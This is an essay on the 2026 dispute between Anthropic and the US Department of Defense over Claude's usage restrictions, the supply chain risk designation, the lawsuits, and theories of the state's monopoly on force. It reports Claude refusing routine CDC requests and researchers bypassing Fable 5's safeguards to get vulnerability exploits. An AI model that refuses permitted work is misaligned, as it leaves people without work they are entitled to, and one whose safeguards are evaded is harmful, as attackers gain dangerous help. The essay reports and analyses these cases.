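# Whether AI Developers May Set Terms for the US Government, and the Case for State Control of Lethal Force

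## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, clashed over two terms in the policy governing the military's use of Claude, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department wanted both terms removed, and Anthropic refused. President Donald Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created with sabotage in mind. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. The dispute has also revived older arguments about the state, in particular the idea, made famous by the sociologist Max Weber, that a state is the body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force in its territory.

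Since September 2025, the Department of Defense has had a second title, the Department of War, under an executive order that the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites. The parties use that title in court.

### Claude in the Department before the dispute

Claude is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the handful of companies that make such models. A model at the frontier one year is usually well behind it the next. Claude is a large language model, a system trained on huge datasets until it has learned the patterns of language well enough to answer questions, write software or summarise a file. Given access to other programs, it can also carry out tasks with many steps under little or no supervision. Such models sometimes behave in ways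 their developers did not intend, and the risk grows when nobody is watching each step.

The same model can draft a memo or sort through foreign intelligence, so a supplier that objects to some uses often relies on usage restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid those uses. Anthropic's customers agree to a usage policy made up of such terms.

The facts up to the lawsuits are largely undisputed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in one of the two cases, gives the fullest account of them. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. After 18 months of vetting, the Department's security agency granted Anthropic a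 Top Secret facility clearance, which let the company support classified projects. In June 2025 the Department and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified cloud work.

In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic the two-year agreement at the centre of the later dispute. It was worth up to $200 million and was meant to bring AI into the Department's work. A month later Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced that Claude Gov would be available to all three branches of government. Defence staff liked Claude Gov, partly because it was easy to use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*.

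By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the Department was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. But at all times it "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to a company declaration that the court quoted. Anthropic worded these two restrictions a little differently in public. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in February the company refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Nothing in Anthropic's agreement ruled out mass surveillance of foreigners, as an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) points out. Anthropic also had no technical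 means of enforcing either restriction.

### From the negotiations to the designation

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's new AI platform. The Department told Anthropic that it would have to remove every usage restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

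From 4 December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued the point by email and traded drafts. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI had made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to deal with. He also offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier.

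Michael came away from a meeting on 4 December with a different worry, that Anthropic's leaders expected the Department to call them in real time for permission whenever it needed an exception to a restriction. His account, in a later declaration to the court, is the most concrete basis the Department has given for its charge that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any limit on operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

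On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, made the Department's bargaining position general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Department contract for AI services. The section containing the order was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The same month Amodei published a long essay in which he called for hard limits on the abuse of AI within democracies and named surveillance and autonomous weapons among the dangers. News reports of the negotiations had begun to appear by then, and in the emails both Michael and Amodei complained about the "noise".

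Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government does not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Department had plenty of other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, its partners and every other agency. Alternatively, the Department might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president require companies to give priority to government orders.

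Amodei responded publicly on 26 February. He conceded that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said that AI could undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, he wrote. In a passage that the Council on Foreign Relations quotes, he added that the company would much rather keep serving the Department with the two safeguards in place, and would help with a smooth handover if the Department dropped it. The Pentagon's top research official replied on social media that Amodei was "a liar" with "a God-complex".

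At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that Anthropic was a "radical left, woke company" (in capitals) that had tried to strong-arm the Department and "force them to obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He added that it was up to the commander-in-chief and the leaders the president appoints to decide how the military fights. He directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Department and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help in the meantime.

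A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X, accusing Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and describing its real aim as "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the Department must have unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, and that the fate of the armed forces was a matter for the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". He ordered the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and immediately barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business. Anthropic was still to keep supplying the Department for up to six months.

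The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and within about a week the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access.

Hours after the break, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department. According to the University of Oxford, OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purposes" clause and negotiated safeguards that reportedly cover the same two subjects, although the contract is not public. In an internal memo that the news site The Information published, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" and wrote that the Department disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had held to its red lines.

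The formal designation is dated 3 March, and the letter reached Anthropic the next day. The statute Hegseth cited in the letter defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The letter was much narrower than the post on X. Legally, it shut Anthropic out of contracts and subcontracts for national security systems but did not affect the company's other business with defence contractors. In a four-page supporting memorandum, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, had insisted on terms stricter than the law, and had grown hostile in the press. On the morning of 4 March, after the designation had been signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

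They did not reach an agreement. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. No American company had received such a designation before. Anthropic estimated that, if the designation and the related business restrictions stood in full, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers tied to the Department, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars.

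### The lawsuits and the position in December 2026

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because the Department had relied on two procurement statutes. It filed one in the federal district court in San Francisco and the other directly in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which hears challenges under one of those statutes, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

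In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, holding that the government had retaliated against the company's speech, denied it due process and broken administrative law (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). In Washington, the appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation while reviewing it, citing the active military conflict. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the government, finding that Hegseth had acted within the 2018 Act and the Constitution (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the result a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

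The two courts ruled on designations under different statutes, so both rulings can formally stand, although the courts plainly disagree about the Constitution. Lin struck down the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic and the steps agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order. The designation under the 2018 Act survives. Neither Lin's March injunction nor the August judgment required the Department to buy anything from Anthropic.

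On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had become public by early December. In April the government had appealed against the provisional order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's. That appeal waited on the D.C. Circuit case and was still open in October.

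On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the Department's fast-tracked migration to other companies' models. In early October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government have been warmer. In April it announced a programme to use Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed several agencies on it. Amodei had what the company called productive talks with senior White House officials on 17 April, and according to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. Administration officials differ in what they say about the company, as Curi (2026) observed in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* on 3 September, after remarks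 by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, prompted the Department to restate its position. No new contract talks between Anthropic and the Department were publicly known by early December.

The dispute raised two separate questions. The first is whether the company that makes an AI model may limit the military's use of it, or whether only Congress, the courts and the Department may do so. The second is what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. Nobody in the litigation denies that the Department may switch to another supplier, and Amodei offered to help it do so, but the parties disagree about what further action it may take against the company.

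## When a supplier's terms become power over policy

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, and Amodei said that the company had never objected to a particular operation. They disagreed partly about facts, but they also failed to distinguish between several kinds of control. A supplier can decline to sell, forbid certain uses as a condition of sale, build a limit into the product, reserve a right to approve individual operations, or keep the ability to switch the product off. If a supplier declines to sell, the government can still use another company's product as it likes, whereas a supplier that can switch its product off can stop a mission that has already begun.

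### Five kinds of limit

When a company declines to sell, the government can still buy elsewhere or build its own. In 2018 Google's engineers revolted over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company gave up the work "after a damaging internal fight", according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The Pentagon carried on with other contractors. Palantir, a data-analysis company, now supplies Maven Smart Systems, a platform for analysing intelligence and targeting weapons, and its Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, according to Reuters. Google itself came back in 2025, when it dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance and signed a prototype agreement with the Department, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*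 (2026).

Under a contractual use limit, the customer has the product and promises to use it only in agreed ways. If the customer breaks that promise, the supplier can complain, sue or end the contract, but only once it finds out.

A developer can enforce limits technically, without relying on a promise, by training the model to refuse certain requests or by putting a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, between the user and the model. These limits take effect at the moment of use, whether or not anyone at the supplier is watching, and they can block work that neither side meant to forbid. Some overblocking is deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless, because a wide margin makes it harder for a dangerous request to slip through.

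An approval right requires the customer to get the supplier's consent to a particular operation, before it starts or while it is under way. This is a veto in the ordinary sense, because it gives someone outside the chain of command partial control over a military decision.

A supplier's off switch depends more on its technical ability than on its terms. If it runs a service from its own machines, it can usually stop the service even if it has promised not to. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. That September Ukraine asked for coverage off Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet with drone boats, and Musk refused. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had turned the coverage off, but he later corrected this because coverage there had never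 been on. In the corrected account, Musk exercised something like an approval right, since he learned of a specific attack and decided against it. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers in September 2022 to cut existing coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counter-offensive, and that troops lost their communications. That would be a use of the off switch, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

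### What Anthropic could do to the Department

Anthropic had no comparable control over Claude. Its part in deployment ended when it handed a finished model to the Department or to one of the Department's main contractors. After that, the model did not learn from use or degrade by itself, and Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what anyone typed into it. Makers of ordinary software can send out a patch, but to change Claude's behaviour Anthropic had to train a new model to replace the old one completely. The cloud providers and the Department tested each new model before approving it. Anthropic gave this evidence to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the government did not rebut it.

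The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can spot harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot affect what the model does.

The two restrictions were therefore only contractual limits. Anyone with a veto over operations would have known how the military was using Claude. If an analyst had used Claude for surveillance that the contract barred, Anthropic would have heard of it from a contractor, a leak or the press, if at all. When reporters later asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran, he did not know, The Intercept notes.

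By August the government had largely dropped Michael's claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle or hide a "backdoor" in it. It conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and based its case on whether it could trust the company.

A better argument for the Department starts from the behaviour that Anthropic trains into Claude, which stays in the model after the handover. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the D.C. Circuit's observation that such built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In the best-documented case, a civilian one from 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A request that looks alarming from an anonymous member of the public may be routine at a disease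 agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or disliked the solution.

The refusals at the health agency caused little harm, but a soldier might not have time to wait for a fix. According to Lawfare, the government fears that undisclosed guardrails would impose the company's private morality in the field and put lives at risk. The Department already tests models before deploying them and can look for such guardrails then, although no set of tests covers every situation. The government did not explain in its record why its own tests would be inadequate for Claude in particular. The worry is reasonable, and it applies equally to a model from OpenAI or Google.

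Michael said Anthropic expected real-time calls for exceptions, which would come closer to an approval right. Lin described the same exchange as an offer to permit exceptions, and the two descriptions can both be true. Under a flat ban, the supplier has no part in any operation because the customer has nothing to ask it for. Allowing exceptions gives the customer more freedom, but someone at the company must then decide, perhaps during an attack, whether a case qualifies. The Department had good reason to dislike an offer that would have put Anthropic in the chain of command, although the two sides could have dealt with the problem by agreeing on the exceptions in advance or by letting commanders decide and report afterwards. Even on Michael's account, the calls would have concerned only the two barred uses, and Anthropic could not have stopped an officer from going ahead without calling.

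Vague wording can give a supplier an approval right that nobody asked for. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official complained of a large grey area around the two restrictions and said that negotiating individual uses with the company was unworkable. An officer who is unsure whether a project counts as mass surveillance asks a lawyer, the lawyer asks the supplier, and the supplier's answer becomes the rule. But Anthropic could not see the prompts, so the Department could have decided the doubtful cases without asking and left the company to object later.

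A conversation in January did more damage to Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon than any contract clause. American forces had just captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, and officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens. Soon afterwards, at a routine check-in, an Anthropic official discussed the operation with a senior executive at Palantir, through whose platform the government used Claude. The executive thought Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon, according to a Semafor report quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Anthropic denied that it had objected, and Amodei told the Department so before the designation. Lin's order records no attempt by the company to stop the use in question. The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, referred to a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.

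A question asked after a raid does not limit anything, but this one alarmed the Pentagon because the Pentagon had no other supplier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's account of the reaction on a podcast. He wondered what would happen if the software went down, or "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight. He took the worry to Hegseth, and the Department's leaders realised how dependent they were on one supplier "without another alternative". An outage, a guardrail and a refusal are different faults. Anthropic could not have deliberately caused any of them during a raid with a model already in place, but the Department still depended on the company.

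### OpenAI's arrangement

OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic refused, yet by its own account it kept more control over its models once they were in use. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the arrangement and reproduces parts of the contract. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI has full discretion over its "safety stack", the layers of protection around the model, and can run and update classifiers to check for itself whether anyone crosses its red lines. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI may terminate the contract if the Department breaks it.

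OpenAI lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract wording it published is narrower. It allows the Department to use the system for all lawful purposes, and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the Department's own policy requires human control. On 2 March the parties added a bar on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI also said the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement before using its services.

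Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the contract excluded the intelligence agencies. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Another former official, who had worked on military AI at the Pentagon and spoke anonymously, called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card".

The Department replaced Anthropic, which could not access or alter its model after delivery, with OpenAI, which operates and updates the filters around its own. Anyone who fears interference during an operation has more reason to fear it under OpenAI's arrangement, at least as OpenAI describes it. The published terms give OpenAI an ongoing technical means of limiting use, which Anthropic never had on Claude Gov, but they leave open whether OpenAI could also cut off the service remotely.

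Contract documents that the news site The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit confirm part of this. An amendment dated 27 February lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of its text. The documents released for Google and xAI, Musk's AI company, have no such section, but by early September the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

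Another of the papers appears to show the Department trying to weaken the technical limit. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), it describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft and that the Department agreed to remove the language after OpenAI rejected it. The Department denies that the phrase is in any active contract with OpenAI. The reporters had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer first told them that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. Whether the document was a draft or the signed version, the Department wanted the clause. It would have dealt with the kind of trouble the health agency had with Claude, but it might also have removed refusals that OpenAI considers essential.

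Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks people have spent too long on the deal's legal wording. He argues in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, on Windows on Theory, that the safeguards OpenAI builds, and how well it can monitor them, matter more. A filter against mass surveillance need not catch every request, because surveillance on that scale takes a great many of them. Barak gives the contract less credit on weapons. A drone has to keep working when the enemy jams its signals, so nobody was likely to steer one with a large model in a distant data centre. The cloud-only rule therefore excludes a use that was already unlikely, and it doesn't stop a model from helping people choose targets.

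### Four tests of policy power

A supplier has power over policy when it can force a government to change what it does by controlling something the government cannot readily replace. A usage restriction gives the supplier that power only if the government would rather give up the forbidden use than the product. That choice depends on what else the government can buy, how much switching would cost, whether the supplier can enforce the restriction, and whether it can act during an operation. These factors change from month to month, so any judgement about a supplier's power over policy should state the date it applies to.

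In February 2026 the Department had no ready substitute for Claude, which had until then been the only frontier model cleared for its classified networks. Michael later called this reliance on one supplier a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any single supplier might fall behind. On 1 May (the date given in Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026), the Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on those networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the aim as an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock".

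The list of eight companies overstates the Department's choice of suppliers for leading models. It includes three of the four developers that won prototype agreements in 2025: OpenAI, Google and xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are there largely as cloud providers, NVIDIA is chiefly a chipmaker, and Reflection is a young company. The Department probably has about three suppliers for a model close to the best available, and SpaceX, which made the Starlink decisions, owns one of them, xAI.

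A substitute supplier must also offer different terms. OpenAI wrote that several other frontier labs generally share its red lines, and Axios reported in February that executives at OpenAI and Google had some of Anthropic's concerns and might fear revolts among their engineers. If all three labs barred the same use, three contracts would help the Department no more than one, and a few companies could together have a power over policy that none had alone. That did not happen in 2026, because Anthropic's rivals signed.

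Open-weight models limit how much suppliers could withhold, even if they acted together. Anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, so the makers cannot withdraw them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. Kimi is Chinese, and the Pentagon is unlikely to trust it with secrets. But if every closed lab refused to supply the Pentagon, it could still use the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, which was about six months behind.

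Switching away from Anthropic's products disrupted the Department's work. The 180 days allowed for removing them ended at the start of September. Two weeks into that period, in March, Reuters found users stalling. Some staff had gone back to using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, a task Claude used to do, and developers were about to lose the AI agents they had built. Palantir had used Claude's coding tool to build parts of Maven and would have to rebuild them. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

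The removal ran late, but by much less than Saunders's figure suggested. Vincent reports that Michael put the move of classified work at about 90 per cent complete on 10 September, and that Palantir's share had been finished months earlier. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's reporting, cites BBC sources who said that the military was still using Claude in early October, including in operations against Iran. The Department then confirmed that it had stopped using Claude. The process took about seven months.

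The Department's loss in quality is harder to judge. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. In March, one contractor had called Claude the best model and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael had a decision to defend, the contractor had seen only the first weeks of the switch, and the models had changed by September. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home equalled four hours of work on government systems, but blamed the gap on features missing from the Department's platform, such as the ability to build agents.

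Anthropic failed two of the tests outright, because it could neither enforce its terms nor act during an operation. It could only withhold new models, and the military would still have the old version of Claude, which would work as well as before even as competitors overtook it. Withholding new versions would take months to have any effect, and the Department replaced Claude in about seven months. So in February Anthropic could cause the Department fairly serious problems, but could not stop it from doing anything.

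The result supports this, since the Department kept its "any lawful use" policy and changed suppliers. But within hours of the break, it accepted terms from OpenAI on the same two subjects, which is evidence against it. The public quarrel may have made the Department more willing to put something in writing. OpenAI says it asked the government to offer every lab the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. However, OpenAI's terms kept lawful use as the general rule, and the Department had refused to compromise on that point.

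Starlink in 2022 met all four tests much more fully. Ukraine had no comparable network at the front, replacing it would have taken far longer than the battle, and SpaceX could enforce its decision at once from its own equipment. By the same tests, the Department should worry about any AI service that a supplier operates live, including those it has bought since dropping Claude. Michael's remedy is redundancy, and in March Michael said of the AI companies, "I want all of them," on identical terms. Having several suppliers protects the Department when one withdraws, provided the Department's staff can move a task to another model within hours. The experience with Claude suggests they could not yet do so in the spring.

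### Mythos and the June shutdown

Events in April are the best evidence that a government may need a particular company after all. Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and agencies began adopting it while the Department's designation of Anthropic under the 2018 Act was in force. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use the model, and the NSA, which is part of the Department, was among the bodies already deploying it. Lin remarked that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work this way with a company it called an intolerable risk.

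A likely explanation is that the Department no longer had a substitute. It could find another model to summarise intelligence, but if Mythos found flaws that no other model could, going without it meant leaving those flaws for someone else to discover. This dependence on a frontier supplier arose within weeks of the designation.

Anthropic does not seem to have gained any power over policy from Mythos. The company gave government partners access and committed resources at no cost to national security customers, and there is no public sign that it asked for the two restrictions back in return. The Department did not withdraw the designation either. Still, Mythos shows how much the government might have lost that spring if Anthropic had refused outright. Anthropic's lead of a few months in cybersecurity may not last long as other developers catch up.

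In June the government showed that it could shut off the supplier. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either version, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

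According to Anthropic, the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could reproduce the exploit. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests than before. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the breach look minor.

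The directive took effect immediately and left both services without users for more than two weeks. Anthropic never had comparable power over the Department, which kept using Claude for seven months after ordering its removal. The ability to shut a model down also depends on where it runs. In June, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer at once because it controlled access to the model, but it could not switch off the copies of Claude on the Department's networks. A government that wants to prevent its supplier from cutting it off should want its own copies, though it will prefer that the supplier control access if it wants to be able to shut a model down everywhere.

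These tests are harder to apply to a company's unreleased models. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Comparisons of open-weight models with the companies' public ones understate how far outsiders lag behind the labs' internal models. Officials cannot plan a substitute for a capability they do not know about, and a company could choose which parts of the government got it first. No public evidence shows that either company has used a withheld model as a bargaining tool.

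After the June shutdown, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with its technical staff present during testing. That would narrow the gap in knowledge, but the promise applies to testing before a broad release. Axios also found employees debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The government might never get to test such a model, because it might never approach a broad release.

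## The state's monopoly on legitimate force

How much power a supplier has over a government is a separate question from whether it has the right to use that power. Even a company that the Department could easily replace might have no right to tell soldiers how to use its product. People who think companies have no such right often start from the state's monopoly on legitimate force, as the economics writer Noah Smith did in writing about Anthropic. The phrase began as a definition in sociology, and that limits what anyone can prove with it.

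### Weber's definition

Max Weber's *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave to students in Munich in January 1919 during the German revolution, defines a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on "the legitimate use of physical force" within a particular territory. He thought a state's aims could not distinguish it from other organisations, because states have at some time taken on almost every task and no task has always belonged to them alone, so he defined it by the means it uses.

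A state claims authority over everyone in its territory, including visitors and people who would rather not belong, whereas the authority of a church or clan follows its members wherever they live.

According to Weber, the state claims to be the only source of the right to use force. People other than officials may use force as far as the state permits, so a boxer or a nightclub bouncer does not violate the monopoly.

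The state must also succeed in its claim to this monopoly. No state prevents every murder, but a successful state gets people to regard murder as a crime and not as the act of a rival authority. Success comes in degrees, so it makes sense to ask whether the monopoly is weakening as powerful technology spreads.

Weber used "legitimate" to mean "considered to be legitimate". He meant that people accept a ruler's authority, whether out of long custom, devotion to an exceptional leader or trust in legal rules. The definition does not require that they be right to accept it, so a tyranny that its subjects believe in can satisfy it as well as a democracy can.

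Weber was therefore describing what states are. The claim that one body ought to hold the sole right to authorise force needs a moral argument, which his definition does not contain. If a company broke a state's monopoly, the definition would imply that the state had become less of a state, but not that the company had done anything wrong.

### Why one body should decide about force

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that promises with no sword behind them are only words, so where there is no common power over people, each has to rely on his own strength for his security. Joining a small band does not help much, since a few more recruits on the other side can tip the balance. A large crowd is no safer if its members all follow their own judgement about how to fight, because they get in one another's way. Even a crowd that unites for one war will fall out when the enemy has gone. Hobbes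 concluded that people need a permanent superior on whom they all confer their power, and who may "use the strength and means of them all" for their peace and common defence.

This is a good argument against private armies but a weaker one for a ruler without limits, because a ruler who commands everyone's strength is dangerous too. Hobbes anticipated this objection. Writing just after a civil war, he replied in the next chapter, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, that the worst a government can do to its people in general is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of such a war. Readers who know the history of the twentieth century will find this harder to accept.

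John Locke argued in *The Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690) that without government everyone has the right to punish wrongdoers, and so everyone is a judge in his own case. Self-love makes people lenient towards themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish others too harshly. Locke thought they do better to give the power of punishing to the community, which decides by settled laws and impartial judges. He added that a victim may be in the right but too weak to punish the offender. But his argument rests mainly on impartiality, which also limits the ruler. An absolute monarch is a judge in his own case too, and Locke thought a person worse off at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than at the mercy of 100,000 separate men. He concluded that rulers hold their power in trust for the public good and must govern by laws they have declared in advance.

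Hobbes and Locke disagree most sharply when the government is itself a party to the dispute. Hobbes thought that if a subject accuses the sovereign of breaking an agreement, nobody can judge between them, and pressing the accusation leads back to war. Locke held that people who have no judge to appeal to against their ruler are still in the state of nature with respect to that ruler. The Department and Anthropic disagreed about whether Claude was reliable enough for certain uses and whether existing law dealt with others. A follower of Hobbes would let the government decide, while Locke's reasoning implies that neither party should have the final say and that legislators and judges should settle what the law leaves open.

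### What makes rule legitimate

Reasons for having a state do not show that a particular state has the right to rule. That right is legitimacy in the moral sense, as opposed to Weber's, and philosophers have proposed several sources for it.

John Locke based the state's legitimacy on consent. He wrote that nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it, though the agreement might be tacit. David Hume objected that nearly all actual states began in violence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces how later writers tried to rescue the idea of consent. Immanuel Kant asked whether everyone could have consented to a law, which avoids Hume's objection by making the contract a thought experiment. But A. John Simmons, a contemporary follower of Locke, replies that hypothetical consent shows only that a state is worth having, not that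 any particular person has agreed to obey it.

Democratic accounts hold that legitimacy comes from how a decision is made. Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that laws bind citizens who take an active part in justifying them, and many later theorists ask for a process in which everyone can participate as an equal. These accounts explain better than consent does why the losers of a fair vote should go along with the result. They also favour an elected government over the executives of an AI company. It is less clear how much of that legitimacy passes from the voters to a defence official negotiating a contract.

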